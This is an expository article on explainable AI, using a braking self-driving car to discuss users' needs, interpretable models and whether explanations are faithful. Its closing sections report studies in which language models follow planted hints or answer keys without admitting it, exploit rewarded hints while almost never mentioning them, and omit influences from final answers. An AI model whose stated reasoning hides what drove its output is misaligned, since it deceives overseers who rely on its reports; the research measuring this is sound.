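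To find out what belongs at each level, a designer lists a person's goals, the decisions each goal requires, and the information each decision requires. Sanneman and Shah give the example of a rover on another planet. Its engineer needs to know how much charge the battery has, how much power the trip to the next site will take, and whether enough will remain for the scientific work there. A skilled engineer might work out the third from the first two, but such calculations are often too complex or too slow to do by hand, so the software should provide the answer.

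According to Sanneman and Shah, much of the research on explainable AI supports comprehension, or understanding why a system acted as it did. The supervisor's decision depends more on projection, or predicting what the system will do next. Knowing why the car stopped helps mainly if it also helps the supervisor predict whether the car will start again.

Each explanation also takes attention. A supervisor who is dealing with another car may miss it or take in only half of it. Designers therefore have to limit the size and number of messages, but it isn't clear by how much. Some of the researchers Sanneman and Shah cite aim for the shortest explanation that works, while others found that completeness improved accuracy and trust more than brevity did.

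### What the system does not know

A system's behavior is hardest to predict in situations that are new to it. Tomsett, Preece and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI*, consider a military analyst who has to use allied forces' AI tools and has no time to learn when each one goes wrong. They argue that such a person needs explanations to see what the AI "knows" and estimates of its uncertainty to see what it does not "know".

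In their example, a neural network distinguishes two types of enemy vehicle. The explanation for one vehicle shows that the network relied on its camouflage. The analyst knows that the enemy uses the same patterns on different vehicles, so they suspect a mistake. The next vehicle has a pattern that was not in the training data. An explanation alone could mislead the analyst here, because the features it highlights may mean nothing for such an input. With a high uncertainty estimate as well, the analyst would know to disregard the answer.

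Tomsett and colleagues separate two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the situation itself. A blurred pale shape may not show enough detail to tell a bag from a child, and more training data would not help. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, as when a network has never encountered a steel plate, and more data would reduce it. A report of "67% debris" does not separate the two. The figure could be based on 300 similar scenes, 200 of them with debris, or on only three, two of them with debris.

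People need help understanding a system's uncertainty, but how best to help them is less clear. They reason poorly with probabilities, although they make some errors less often when they see frequencies, such as "two in three objects like this were debris". A survey that Tomsett and colleagues cite found no systematic studies of how epistemic uncertainty affects people's decisions.

### What professionals and laypeople ask for

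Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems, in fields such as software development, intelligence analysis and law. The interviewees wanted to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they got. Four did not care how the AI worked or did not need to know. This lack of interest is probably real, because the consent form had introduced the research as a way to tailor explanations of "black boxes", which should have encouraged people to ask for explanations.

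They asked more often about the data, including what data the developers had used to train the system and whether those data matched the situation in which they themselves would use it. They also wanted to see edge cases, unusual situations at the limits of what a system can handle. Many preferred to explore the system, for instance by changing one input and watching what happened. Others wanted to talk to a developer they trusted. One person had learned more from strangers on YouTube than from any official explanation.

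Hoffman and colleagues turned the answers into a "Playbook", a table that lists, for each role, what people want explained and whom or what they need access to. Trainers, for example, want a rich collection of edge cases so that they can teach users to notice when one is approaching. Evaluators want to reach the developers when a system does something bizarre. People in different roles often wanted the same explanations, although the researchers had expected each role to need its own. This overlap supports Zhou and Danks's decision to sort people by goal instead of job. The sample is narrow, though, because the researchers recruited through their own contacts and everyone they interviewed had a postgraduate degree.

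Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *EUCA*, interviewed people more like the passenger, 32 adults in the Vancouver area with no technical knowledge of AI. The interviews used four imagined decisions: pricing a house, checking one's risk of diabetes, buying a self-driving car, and studying for a biology exam with a bird-recognition tool. Participants first said what they would want to know, then chose and ranked cards showing 12 forms of explanation and background information.

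When the goal was to decide whether to trust the AI, participants chose the card showing its overall performance in 20 of 40 card sorts. They chose the card showing its output, including how certain it was, equally often, and the feature attribution card in 17 sorts. These figures cover the house, diabetes and bird tasks but exclude the car task, which dealt with safety instead. In the car task, people wanted test results from many kinds of scenario, above all extreme ones such as a pedestrian jumping out. Some wanted to try the car themselves.

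In a part of the car task similar to the unexplained stop, participants imagined that the car sometimes drove much more slowly than they expected. One dismissed overall performance as "too general" and wanted to know why the car was slowing down in that particular case. A rider surprised by what the car does wants a reason for it, even though it is reasonable to ask about the car's overall record before buying it.

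Much like the passenger who trusts the experts' verdict, some participants would rather have relied on a company's reputation, government approval or a person who would be liable.

Both groups wanted to know where a system fails, which can help people decide when to follow it. Suppose the earlier system, which gets 80 of 100 recommendations right, gets 72 of 75 right in familiar conditions but only 8 of 25 right in unfamiliar ones. Someone who can tell the conditions apart can follow the 75 and reject the 25. Counted as before, that gives 89 good outcomes (72 right recommendations followed and 17 wrong ones rejected), compared with 80 for following every recommendation.

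Rejecting the system's answers in its weak spot generally helps only if it is wrong there more often than right. If it got 15 of those 25 right, rejecting them all would give 10 good outcomes instead of 15. The person should then keep following it, unless its errors are especially harmful or there is time to check each case.

### Before, during and after

The best time for an explanation depends on what the person can still do. In *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest*, Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger distinguish explanations given before, during and after an event. A car that is about to hand control back to its driver can describe the situation in some detail. During emergency braking, it only has time for a quick warning. Afterwards, an engineer or a court can ask follow-up questions.

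Whether a person needs an explanation also depends on what they have noticed. Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in Automated Driving*, describe a car that slows for a pedestrian who is about to cross. An explanation is redundant and may distract if the driver has seen the pedestrian, but it is critical to safety if they haven't, because they may need to endorse or override the car's action. The paper proposes tracking the driver's gaze to decide when to explain. A driver who has met the same behaviour many times will also stop needing it explained.

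A passenger without a brake pedal can't approve or override the car's decisions. When the car stops and the passenger looks up from a phone, "Stay seated, the car will move shortly" might be more useful than any reason. Reasons matter later, when the passenger decides whether to book again. Even then, the car may not have a satisfying one, because people want to know what it braked for. Rakotonirainy and colleagues point out that newer methods assess danger from an object's position relative to the car's path, which is enough for braking, so a car can brake for something it can't identify.

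People who operate robots in hazardous places have to act on what they learn, sometimes quickly. Luckcuck and colleagues recommend less detail in an emergency, because a long answer could use up the time left to avert the danger. With more time, an inspector may want to know why a robot does not do something. The waste-store rover's dry run, for example, would let the inspector check that the rover follows the safety rule before anyone sends it near a real drum. Similarly, the car's supervisor wants to know why the car is still standing there and why it didn't steer around the plate.

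Answers to "why not" questions may be especially useful. Omeiza and Kunze's *Explainability* reports a user study in which groups received different types of explanation for the same driving events. The group told why the car had not done something else did best on tasks testing their understanding, in every kind of event except near misses. It was also the only group whose positive comments about trust increased.

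After an accident, a court has to establish what happened, what caused it and who was responsible. Buiten and colleagues examine what this requires in a claim for damages. A claim against the manufacturer needs evidence of a defect, such as a failed sensor or training that did not suit the setting, and the court may want failure rates for the whole fleet. A claim against the user depends on what that person knew and whether they could have overridden the system.

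Courts may also ask what the system explained to its users before and during the event, which Buiten and colleagues call second-order explanations. If the supervisor's screen showed "debris, 67%" just before a collision, that message becomes evidence, so the log should store it. It might sometimes be enough for a court to establish that the manufacturer had not tested the car for streets like the one where the collision happened, without knowing exactly what went on inside the car. Buiten and colleagues derive these needs from what a claimant has to prove, not from interviews with judges or lawyers.

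### Why asking people is not enough

Most of the evidence so far is about what information people say they want or what researchers think people's tasks require. Neither shows that the information would improve people's decisions. Zhou and Danks point out that people who say a system is intelligible are reporting only a belief. That belief may be wrong, and other people may have learned from experience when to use a system without being able to put what they learned into words.

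In interviews by Jin and colleagues, every participant intuitively understood feature attribution, and participants chose it in 143 of 248 card sorts across all goals. But some thought it showed causes. One saw that body weight had a higher score than exercise and planned to change their diet instead of going to the gym, although the score showed only how much the AI relied on each factor. Others needed help to understand what the certainty figure meant, and a high figure could lead people to abandon their own judgement. Because the cards contained placeholder content, the study could not show whether they would improve anyone's decisions.

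Knowing a system's overall performance, one of the two most popular choices for trust, can help people decide whether to use the system at all. But the random follower knew its overall performance and still couldn't pick out the bad recommendations.

People can also prefer an explanation for reasons other than its content. Luckcuck and colleagues cite two small studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people often preferred explanations that referred to a robot's goal. In the larger study, the researchers suspected that participants may have liked those explanations simply because they were longer and more detailed.

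Sanneman and Shah recommend a more demanding test from aviation research. Experimenters freeze a simulation at random moments and ask people what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next, then compare the answers with the facts. They could pause just after the car stops and ask the supervisor whether it is about to move. This measures knowledge instead of satisfaction, but it still doesn't measure reliance. Sanneman and Shah accept that a person can understand a situation and perform badly.

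### Needs and available explanations

The information people ask for is still a good guide to the decisions they face. The arithmetic and both sets of interviews support the request to know where a system fails. The table lists the main needs and the explanation types that come closest to meeting them.

| Need | Who has it most | Closest explanation types | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
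| What is it doing? | Passenger, supervisor | Event log, written rationale | A version of the log short enough to read in time |
| Why did it do this? | Passenger, supervisor | Planner's record, model reconciliation, feature attribution | How the neural network arrived at the belief behind the action |
| Why not something else, or why nothing? | Supervisor, inspector | Planner's dry run, counterfactual | Quick answers when a neural network makes the choice |
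| What will it do next? | Supervisor | Planner's current plan, counterfactual | Reliable predictions for new situations |
| Is this action right? | Supervisor | Similar past cases, confidence score | Anything better than an estimate |
| What does it not know? | Supervisor, analyst | Familiarity score | What is unfamiliar, and whether it matters |
| Where does it fail? | Buyer, trainer, supervisor | Similar past cases, internal features | Results by condition, and warning of failures nobody has seen yet |
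| What caused the accident? | Investigator, court | Event log, sufficient and necessary causes, internal features | Whatever the log left out or the simulator gets wrong |
| What did the user know? | Court | Event log | A copy of every message, if the engineers chose to store them |

No type of explanation shows people where a system fails, because each covers only one action or a handful of them. Failure rates by weather, road and time of day come from testing, which covers only the conditions that somebody thought to test. A familiarity score can indicate that the car has left those conditions, but not whether the unfamiliar thing is the plate, which matters, or the colour of the bag, which probably doesn't.

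None of them adapts to what the person has noticed, either. Model reconciliation comes closest, but the car would have to estimate the beliefs of a passenger who was looking at a phone a second ago.

The supervisor most urgently needs to know whether this stop is a false alarm, which may be the hardest question to answer. If the car could reliably detect false alarms, it would not have stopped for one. An explanation can help here mainly when the supervisor has information that the car lacks, as the analyst did about the camouflage. If the supervisor knows that the city covered a trench on that street this morning, a plain photograph of the object might be more useful than the obstacle score and its breakdown by input.

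## Can a system be built to be understood without performing worse?

The neural network that scored the obstacle is the hardest part of the braking car to explain. It is *opaque*, meaning that people can't follow its workings even with full access to it. Heat maps and counterfactuals are *post-hoc* explanations, which analysts compute afterwards for a model not designed to be easy to follow. Engineers could instead use an *interpretable model*, designed so that people can follow how it reaches its output, but many expect such a model to perform worse.

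### A robot that opens medicine bottles

An early experiment measured performance and explanation separately on the same robot. In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) taught a two-armed robot to open medicine bottles with safety caps. They recorded 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove with 26 force sensors, because video doesn't show how hard a hand presses on a cap. They used the recordings to build two models, each of which could choose the robot's next action.

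One was a symbolic planner, in effect a grammar for actions. It gave the probability of each possible next action, such as push, twist or pull, based on the actions so far. People can read it as a diagram. The other was a neural network that translated the forces on the robot's gripper into the equivalent state of a human hand and predicted what a person would do next.

Write *a* for actions, *f* for forces and *G* for the grammar. The planner draws its next action from *p*(*a*ₜ₊₁ | *a*₀…*a*ₜ, *G*), and the touch model predicts from *p*(*a*ₜ₊₁ | *f*ₜ, *a*ₜ). A combined version picks the action with the highest

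*p*(*a*ₜ₊₁ | *a*₀…*a*ₜ, *f*ₜ, *G*),

so it uses the history, the structure of the task and the current feel of the cap.

The robot made 31 attempts at each of five bottles, three from the demonstrations and two new ones. The combined version did best on every bottle, and its overall lead over each single model was too large to be explained by chance. The single models did about equally well overall, but each was better on different bottles. The planner was slightly ahead on a familiar bottle without a lock. The touch model was ahead on the hardest one, which opens only if the gripper pinches the lid in the right places. The planner still did well on the new bottles, while the touch model did much worse.

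For this robot, then, adding a part that people could follow improved performance. Removing the part they couldn't follow would have made it worse.

The researchers then showed videos of the robot to 150 students in five groups. Everyone saw the same two attempts, one successful and one failed. Three groups also saw a live display of the planner's steps, of the forces on the gripper, or of both. A fourth read a short summary after each video, which the researchers had written themselves, and the fifth got no explanation. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they trusted the robot to be able to open a medicine bottle. They then watched a new video without explanations and repeatedly predicted the next action from eight options. Edmonds and colleagues report these averages:

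| Explanation | Trust (0 to 100) | Next actions predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7 | 48% |
| Planner's steps | 81.9 | 64% |
| Forces on the gripper | 75.7 | 54% |
| Both displays | 82.6 | 64% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59% |

The planner display and the combined display clearly raised trust compared with no explanation. The touch display did not, even though the researchers had excluded 13 people who couldn't read it. Seeing the touch model at work therefore did little for people's trust, although that model mattered most on the hardest lock. The text summary improved predictions but did not raise trust.

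The study found higher trust but did not test whether that trust was calibrated. All five groups watched the same robot, yet their average trust ranged from 70 to 83. The researchers did not compare those ratings with the robot's success rate, so we can't tell which group's trust was closest to the right level. They also did not handicap the robot to see whether trust would fall, as Jacovi and Miller's test requires. The prediction task is closer to what a supervisor needs, but the new video showed a successful attempt, so the task did not test whether people could predict a failure.

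### Rudin's case for interpretable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues against using opaque models, even with explanations attached, for decisions such as bail, parole or medical treatment. Rudin says an explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary, but one that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about it in one case in ten, and the reader can't tell which.

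An explanation can closely match a model's predictions and still give the wrong reasons for them. For example, if a model predicts arrest from age and criminal record alone, a rule based on race could imitate it fairly well, because both factors are correlated with race in the data Rudin discusses. The rule would then give a defendant a false reason for the prediction. This objection is weaker against counterfactuals, because analysts find those by running the original model.

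Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was just as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person

- is male and 18 to 20 years old,
- is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
- has more than three prior offences.

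A judge can apply these rules by hand and see that they leave out the seriousness of the current charge, so the judge needs to weigh it separately. COMPAS leaves it out too, but Rudin suspects many judges don't know that. Mistakes are also more likely on a long form. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, independently of each other, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

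The example is weaker than it looks, because COMPAS is secret rather than too complex to understand. As Rudin notes, its documentation suggests that people could follow the score if the company published it. The comparison shows that a long secret score was no better than three public rules, but it doesn't show that interpretable models can match neural networks.

Software found the three rules by searching for the rule list *f* that minimises

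(share of training cases *f* gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules in *f*).

With λ at 0.01, the software adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. Such problems are hard to solve exactly because the number of possible lists is enormous, but the software solved this one in under a minute.

Rudin theorizes that a simple model can perform as well as a complicated one because a limited amount of data usually can't single out one best model. Many different models fit the data almost equally well, and the larger and more varied that set is, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. If this is right, simple models are worth looking for wherever many different methods reach about the same accuracy, and are less likely to be found where one kind of model is much more accurate than the rest.

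Being able to follow a model can also help people improve it. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some from the 1890s. The methods differed by at most 1% in accuracy on any fixed version of the data. The larger gains came from reading the models, finding errors and false assumptions in the data, and starting again. A benchmark that compares models on a fixed dataset does not measure those gains.

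Rudin concedes that interpretable models take more expertise and computing time to build, and that a company may find it hard to sell a model consisting of only three rules. One proposal would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder one would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

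### Tables of data

Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for data in rows and columns with meaningful headings, such as age, income or blood pressure. The idea predates Rudin. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a much older finding by Hand that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones.

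Newer interpretable methods have narrowed the gap. *XNNTab* (2025) compares several interpretable models with XGBoost, a widely used opaque method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. XGBoost outscored the best interpretable model on six of seven datasets, usually by 0.02 or less on a scale from 0 to 1. The choice of interpretable model mattered far more. On one dataset, logistic regression, an older method, scored 0.358, while a new neural network designed to be interpretable scored 0.955 and XGBoost scored 0.974. Someone who judged interpretable models by logistic regression would have good reason to believe that interpretability reduces performance.

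Other researchers start from opaque models that have already learned from many tables, and make only the last step interpretable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) uses a weighted vote among known cases as the last step, and a user can inspect the weights. The best interpretable version averaged 82.87% accuracy across 55 datasets, compared with 82.91% for an ordinary opaque last step and 83.33% for the strongest opaque version, which combines several models.

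Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, instead give each new case its own simple formula. Their software works in four steps:

1. It fits one linear rule, a weighted sum of the inputs, to an opaque model's predictions for the whole dataset.
2. For each new case, it uses the opaque model's internal representation to find the 400 most similar known cases.
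3. It fits a second linear rule to the errors that the first one makes on those 400.
4. It adds the two rules together and predicts with the result.

Because the prediction comes from the final rule, the weights show exactly how much each input added to the score. Across 386 evaluations, the method was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the best opaque model. It beat CatBoost, another popular method based on decision trees, in 266 of those evaluations.

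This is a hybrid that relies heavily on its opaque part. On ten of the datasets, the first linear rule alone was right 76% of the time, and adding the second raised that to 90%. A user can see how the combined rule weighs each input but not why the opaque model classed those 400 cases as similar.

An exact account of how a model works also may not describe the world accurately. Eisenberg and colleagues made test data in which they knew which inputs determined each answer. The largest weights in their interpretable model matched those inputs with an average score of 0.54 out of 1. LIME, a post-hoc method that fits a simple model around a single prediction, averaged 0.71 when they applied it to the opaque model. The researchers don't treat the two as direct competitors, because LIME's output doesn't determine any predictions. But a biologist looking for risk genes might prefer LIME's answer.

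Making a model interpretable now lowers its accuracy on tabular data by about one percentage point, or 11 extra mistakes in 1,000 decisions. That loss is worth accepting if people who can follow the model catch more than 11 mistakes they would otherwise have missed. The figure comes from Eisenberg and colleagues, who used at most 1,600 rows for training, and the gap may be wider with more data.

Finding a good interpretable model also takes time. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Methods that search for the smallest possible model took much longer to train, which they call an "interpretability tax". For yes-or-no predictions, no method was reliably best, and a dataset's characteristics didn't help predict which method would perform best on it, so a team may have to try several.

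### Images and language

Unlike a column in a table, a pixel in a camera image means little by itself, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless even if it were accurate. Rudin proposes a different kind of interpretability for images, based on how experts explain them to each other. For example, a birdwatcher points to a bird's head or throat and says what that part resembles.

During training, a prototype network selects parts of training images as typical of each class, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. Given a new photograph, it finds the parts most similar to these prototypes and uses a weighted sum of the similarities to choose a class. The matched parts are therefore the actual basis for the decision. Rudin reports that such networks were about as accurate as the opaque networks they were based on, although they were harder to train.

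In the braking car, a prototype network might show the supervisor that it had matched the pale shape to part of a crouching child in a training image. The supervisor could compare the two images and disagree. But the network also learned how to measure similarity, and that measure remains opaque, so the supervisor would not see what made the network match a bag to a child.

Building language models to be understood doesn't yet work, and the leading models are all opaque. Thorough testing may be a better reason to rely on them than any explanation of them.

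An opaque model can, however, produce something people can follow. For example, an AI agent that has to sort invoices could read each one and decide where it belongs, or it could write a short program to do the sorting. Someone can read and test the program before using it, so the agent's own workings matter much less. This doesn't help with tasks that need fresh judgement each time, such as answering customers' complaints.

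### Driving models that write their reasons

Driving systems face the difficulties of working with images and must also act quickly. Some developers use *vision-language-action models* instead of making the whole system interpretable. These models take in camera images, write a description, a reason or a decision, and then produce a path for the next few seconds. In some designs the language model generates the path after the text, while in others a separate planner generates it using the language model's internal numbers.

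If the text determined the path, people could read one step of an otherwise opaque system. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* by editing the text of four models while leaving the images unchanged. For example, they changed "nudge left" to "nudge right" and measured how much further the path moved than after a rewording that kept the meaning. They also blanked the cameras to give a sense of how large the effect was.

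Changing the text's meaning had the largest effect in a model called Alpamayo-1.5, where it was 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. Two other models, AutoVLA and ORION, reacted more when the researchers deleted the text or replaced it with filler (16% on average) than when they changed its meaning (3%). The planners apparently needed some text, but its content made little difference.

Text and path can still agree without one determining the other. AutoVLA's path ended on the side stated in its text in 187 of 202 scenes, probably because the same images shaped both. Alpamayo-1.5's path responded more to edits but matched its text in only 71 of 155 scenes, slightly worse than chance. The test uses only the path's endpoint, so a small move to the left on a road that bends right could count as a contradiction. Even so, Alpamayo-1.5's typical endpoints for "left" and "right" were one centimetre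 apart, so a passenger would learn almost nothing from its stated direction.

Training a model to drive can also damage its ability to reason about a scene. *CausalDriveBench* compares four driving models with the general-purpose models their developers started from. The driving models scored 2 to 34 percentage points lower on questions about causes. Two that started from the same model scored 9 points apart, which *CausalDriveBench* attributes to differences in what the training rewarded. Losses were smallest where the training graded answers independently of the planned path. Across all 13 models tested, accuracy on the questions had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the path, so driving well doesn't seem to require a large loss in reasoning.

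### Making the path follow the words

Developers can directly train a model's stated reasoning to agree with what it sees and does. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that reflects how the model decided. They trained one model to check whether a driving model's description fits the scene, its justification fits the description, its decision fits the justification, and its path fits both. They then rewarded the driving model for passing these checks as well as for producing an accurate path.

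On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, 61.4% of outputs passed every check, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for its path. The average distance from the human driver's path grew by only about 4%. The gain is less certain than it looks because Google's Gemini model both supplied the labels for training the checker and graded the results, so part of the improvement may reflect Gemini's mistakes. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can write consistent reasons while computing its path in some other way.

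The researchers hoped that the training would help most with rare dangers. They inserted hazards such as a fire or a falling cyclist into 66 scenes. Their model both identified the hazard in its text and responded to it in its path in about five scenes, compared with about three for each of the three other models they tested. The difference is too small to be good evidence that the training helped, and all four models did badly.

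*Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) achieved much closer agreement between a driving model's text and its planned path by restricting what the text can state. The researchers started with an existing model, MindDrive, whose text gave a decision about speed that contradicted the planned path in 83.5% of frames. In one simulated drive, the text described keeping a slow or moderate speed while the planned path sped up, and the car hit a pedestrian. A separate test compared both the text and the path with a human-quality reference drive. When the two contradicted each other, the text was wrong in 71% of cases and the path in 13%, so a supervisor who stepped in because of the text would usually have overruled a good plan.

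Their own model has to choose one of four decisions (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) and give a target, such as a stopping distance. In training, the researchers paired each scene with every decision that was safe and legal there, and supplied a matching path for each decision. The planner could no longer work out the right path from the scene alone, so it had to use the decision.

On ten simulated test routes, the decision and the planned path then disagreed in only 1.8% of frames. When the researchers forced a different decision, the path followed it at least 99% of the time, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. The model also drove slightly better than MindDrive, scoring 78.5 on the full set of routes. MindDrive scored 73.2 when the researchers ran it on the same hardware, and 78.0 according to its developers. Leaving the alternative paths out of training raised disagreement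 from 2% to 25% and lowered the driving score by 2.9 points. In this case, making the model easier to understand did not make it drive worse. But a model can drive well without such agreement. SimLingo, a model of similar size trained on different data, scored 85.1 although its decisions and planned paths disagreed about half the time.

The design can also combine written rules with neural networks. The planner receives the decision in a fixed form, so a rule such as "stop at a red light" can make the decision instead of the language model. Zhang and colleagues added one rule for traffic lights and one for imminent collisions without retraining anything. The driving score on the ten routes fell slightly, from 53.1 to 51.6.

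A braking car built this way could report "stop within 12 metres" and name the rule that required it. That would be a real improvement for the supervisor, although the car would still rely on a neural network to detect the object. A harder problem is that the car makes a new plan several times a second, and what it went on to do differed from the stated decision in 52.4% of frames. The supervisor could trust the message as a report of the current plan, but it would be a poor guide to what the car does over the next three seconds.

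## Are the explanations true to what the system did?

A message from the car can match its plan and still give the wrong reason for it. Suppose the supervisor's screen shows "Stopping for an unclear object near a pedestrian crossing." Both the object and the crossing were there, but in the Shapley calculation the radar echo added 45 points to the obstacle score and the crossing added only 5. Without the crossing, the score would have been 80, still above the braking threshold of 70. The message is *plausible*, because it makes sense to the reader, but not *faithful*, because it doesn't report what produced the stop.

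An unfaithful explanation can mislead people even when the action was right. If the steel plate was loose, stopping was a good decision, and the supervisor would have no reason to question the message. They would conclude that the car is careful near crossings, and might then rely on it too much at a crossing where a child returns only a weak radar echo. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn of this kind of over-reliance, where the stated reasoning hides the real basis of a decision.

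Correct answers are not evidence that a system's explanations are faithful. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026) measured how much language models' answers depended on earlier text that the reasoning did not present as support. Answers that depended more on such text tended to come with greater uncertainty, but they were not consistently more or less likely to be correct.

### Testing feature attributions

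In a well-known early test, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues checked whether heat maps depend on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and redrew the map each time. A scrambled network can't recognise anything, so a map that explains the network should change. Maps based on plain gradients changed. Maps from a method called guided backpropagation barely changed when the upper layers were random, and still traced the object's outline much as a simple edge detector would.

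However, passing the randomization test proves little. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder et al., 2023) shows that maps containing no useful information can score well on it.

Two reasonable methods can also disagree completely. Take a simple network that uses only the strength of the radar echo, *r*. Its obstacle score starts at 10, rises by 4 points per unit until it reaches 90 at *r* = 20, and then stays there. The steel plate returns an echo of 40. At that point the gradient is zero, so a gradient map gives the radar no credit. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of no echo, gives it

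40 × (½ × 4 + ½ × 0) = 80,

which is all the credit there is. Neither method has made an error. The gradient shows that a slightly weaker echo would have changed nothing, and integrated gradients shows how far the score rose compared with no echo. A supervisor who saw only "radar: 0" would probably conclude that the radar had nothing to do with the stop.

In a second network, the score stays at 10 until the echo reaches 39, then jumps to 90 at 40. Integrated gradients gives the radar 80 points here too, because the shares have to add up to the total rise. The supervisor therefore can't tell from the 80 points whether the car would have stopped for any echo above 15, like the first car, or would have driven on if the echo had been a little weaker, like the second.

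Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). Their result covers methods whose shares add up to the total and that treat sums of models consistently, including SHAP and integrated gradients. If the network is flexible enough, such methods can do no better than random guessing at predicting how it responds to a small change in an input. They suggest deciding what one wants to know and running the network to find out. One run with the echo set to 35 would distinguish the two cars.

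Some newer methods include such runs from the start. Yang and colleagues' patch search for driving planners, for example, tests the patches it selects by running the planner. This makes its results a more reliable account of what the planner used, but the method is too slow for the supervisor.

### The hint test

A chain of thought has no formula behind it that someone could recalculate. Researchers often treat it as an explanation all the same. According to *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), 17 of 27 recent papers on autonomous systems that used chains of thought presented them as a way to interpret the model. The usual way to test that assumption is to influence an answer secretly and see whether the reasoning mentions the influence:

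1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours option A or a file that appears to contain the answer key.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those come with reasoning that acknowledges the hint.

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The models' rates of disclosing the hints they used were often below 20%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives the overall rates as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When training rewarded models for exploiting such hints, the models used the hints more but mentioned them in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

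Hidden influences also occur without any planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models' answers to ordinary questions followed biases that never appeared in the reasoning. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, answer yes again when the rivers are swapped, and give a coherent argument both times.

Young then repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which models disclosed the hint in their reasoning ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its disclosure rate better than its size did. The rate also varied widely by kind of hint, and was only 35.5% when the hint was an answer the model had supposedly given earlier.

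These figures are less precise than they look, because they depend on a judgment about what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young reports that three automatic classifiers gave overall scores up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. For hints that appealed to a user's or expert's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. Differences between models scored in different studies may therefore be due more to the classifiers than to the models.

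An explanation that leaves out a factor may be incomplete rather than false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that this accounts for part of the apparent unfaithfulness. This is a fair defence of the text as a partial record, but it doesn't help the supervisor much if the missing factor decided the action.

Most users read only the final answer, which may leave out what the reasoning contained. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint:

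| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, none of 819 answers contained such words, although 93% of the reasoning texts did. Searching for words is crude, because a word like "pattern" or "source" can appear for other reasons and the search misses paraphrases. But those errors would have to differ greatly between the reasoning texts and the answers to produce a gap between 55.4% and 0.5%. This implies that an AI agent's closing summary can omit an influence that its full reasoning shows.

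### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

Unlike the hint test, which checks for omissions from the text, some tests check for text that has no effect on the answer. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, planted an error in one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. With Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model, the final answer was wrong in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems. The model's normal accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%.

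The planted errors in the mathematics problems were wrong numbers or operations, while the others were false statements, so the comparison doesn't separate difficulty from the kind of error. Jia and Mu therefore also planted numerical errors in harder arithmetic. The rate there was 64.5%, about 16 times the rate on the school problems, so difficulty seems to explain the difference.

On easy problems, the written steps had little effect on the answer, so a person would learn little from reading them about how the model reached it. On hard problems, the steps did matter, but a false step often led to a false answer. This is a concern for AI agents because a false step can come from a search result or another agent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model with extra training in reasoning, followed planted errors less often. Manalu and colleagues ran a similar kind of test when they edited the text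 of driving models.

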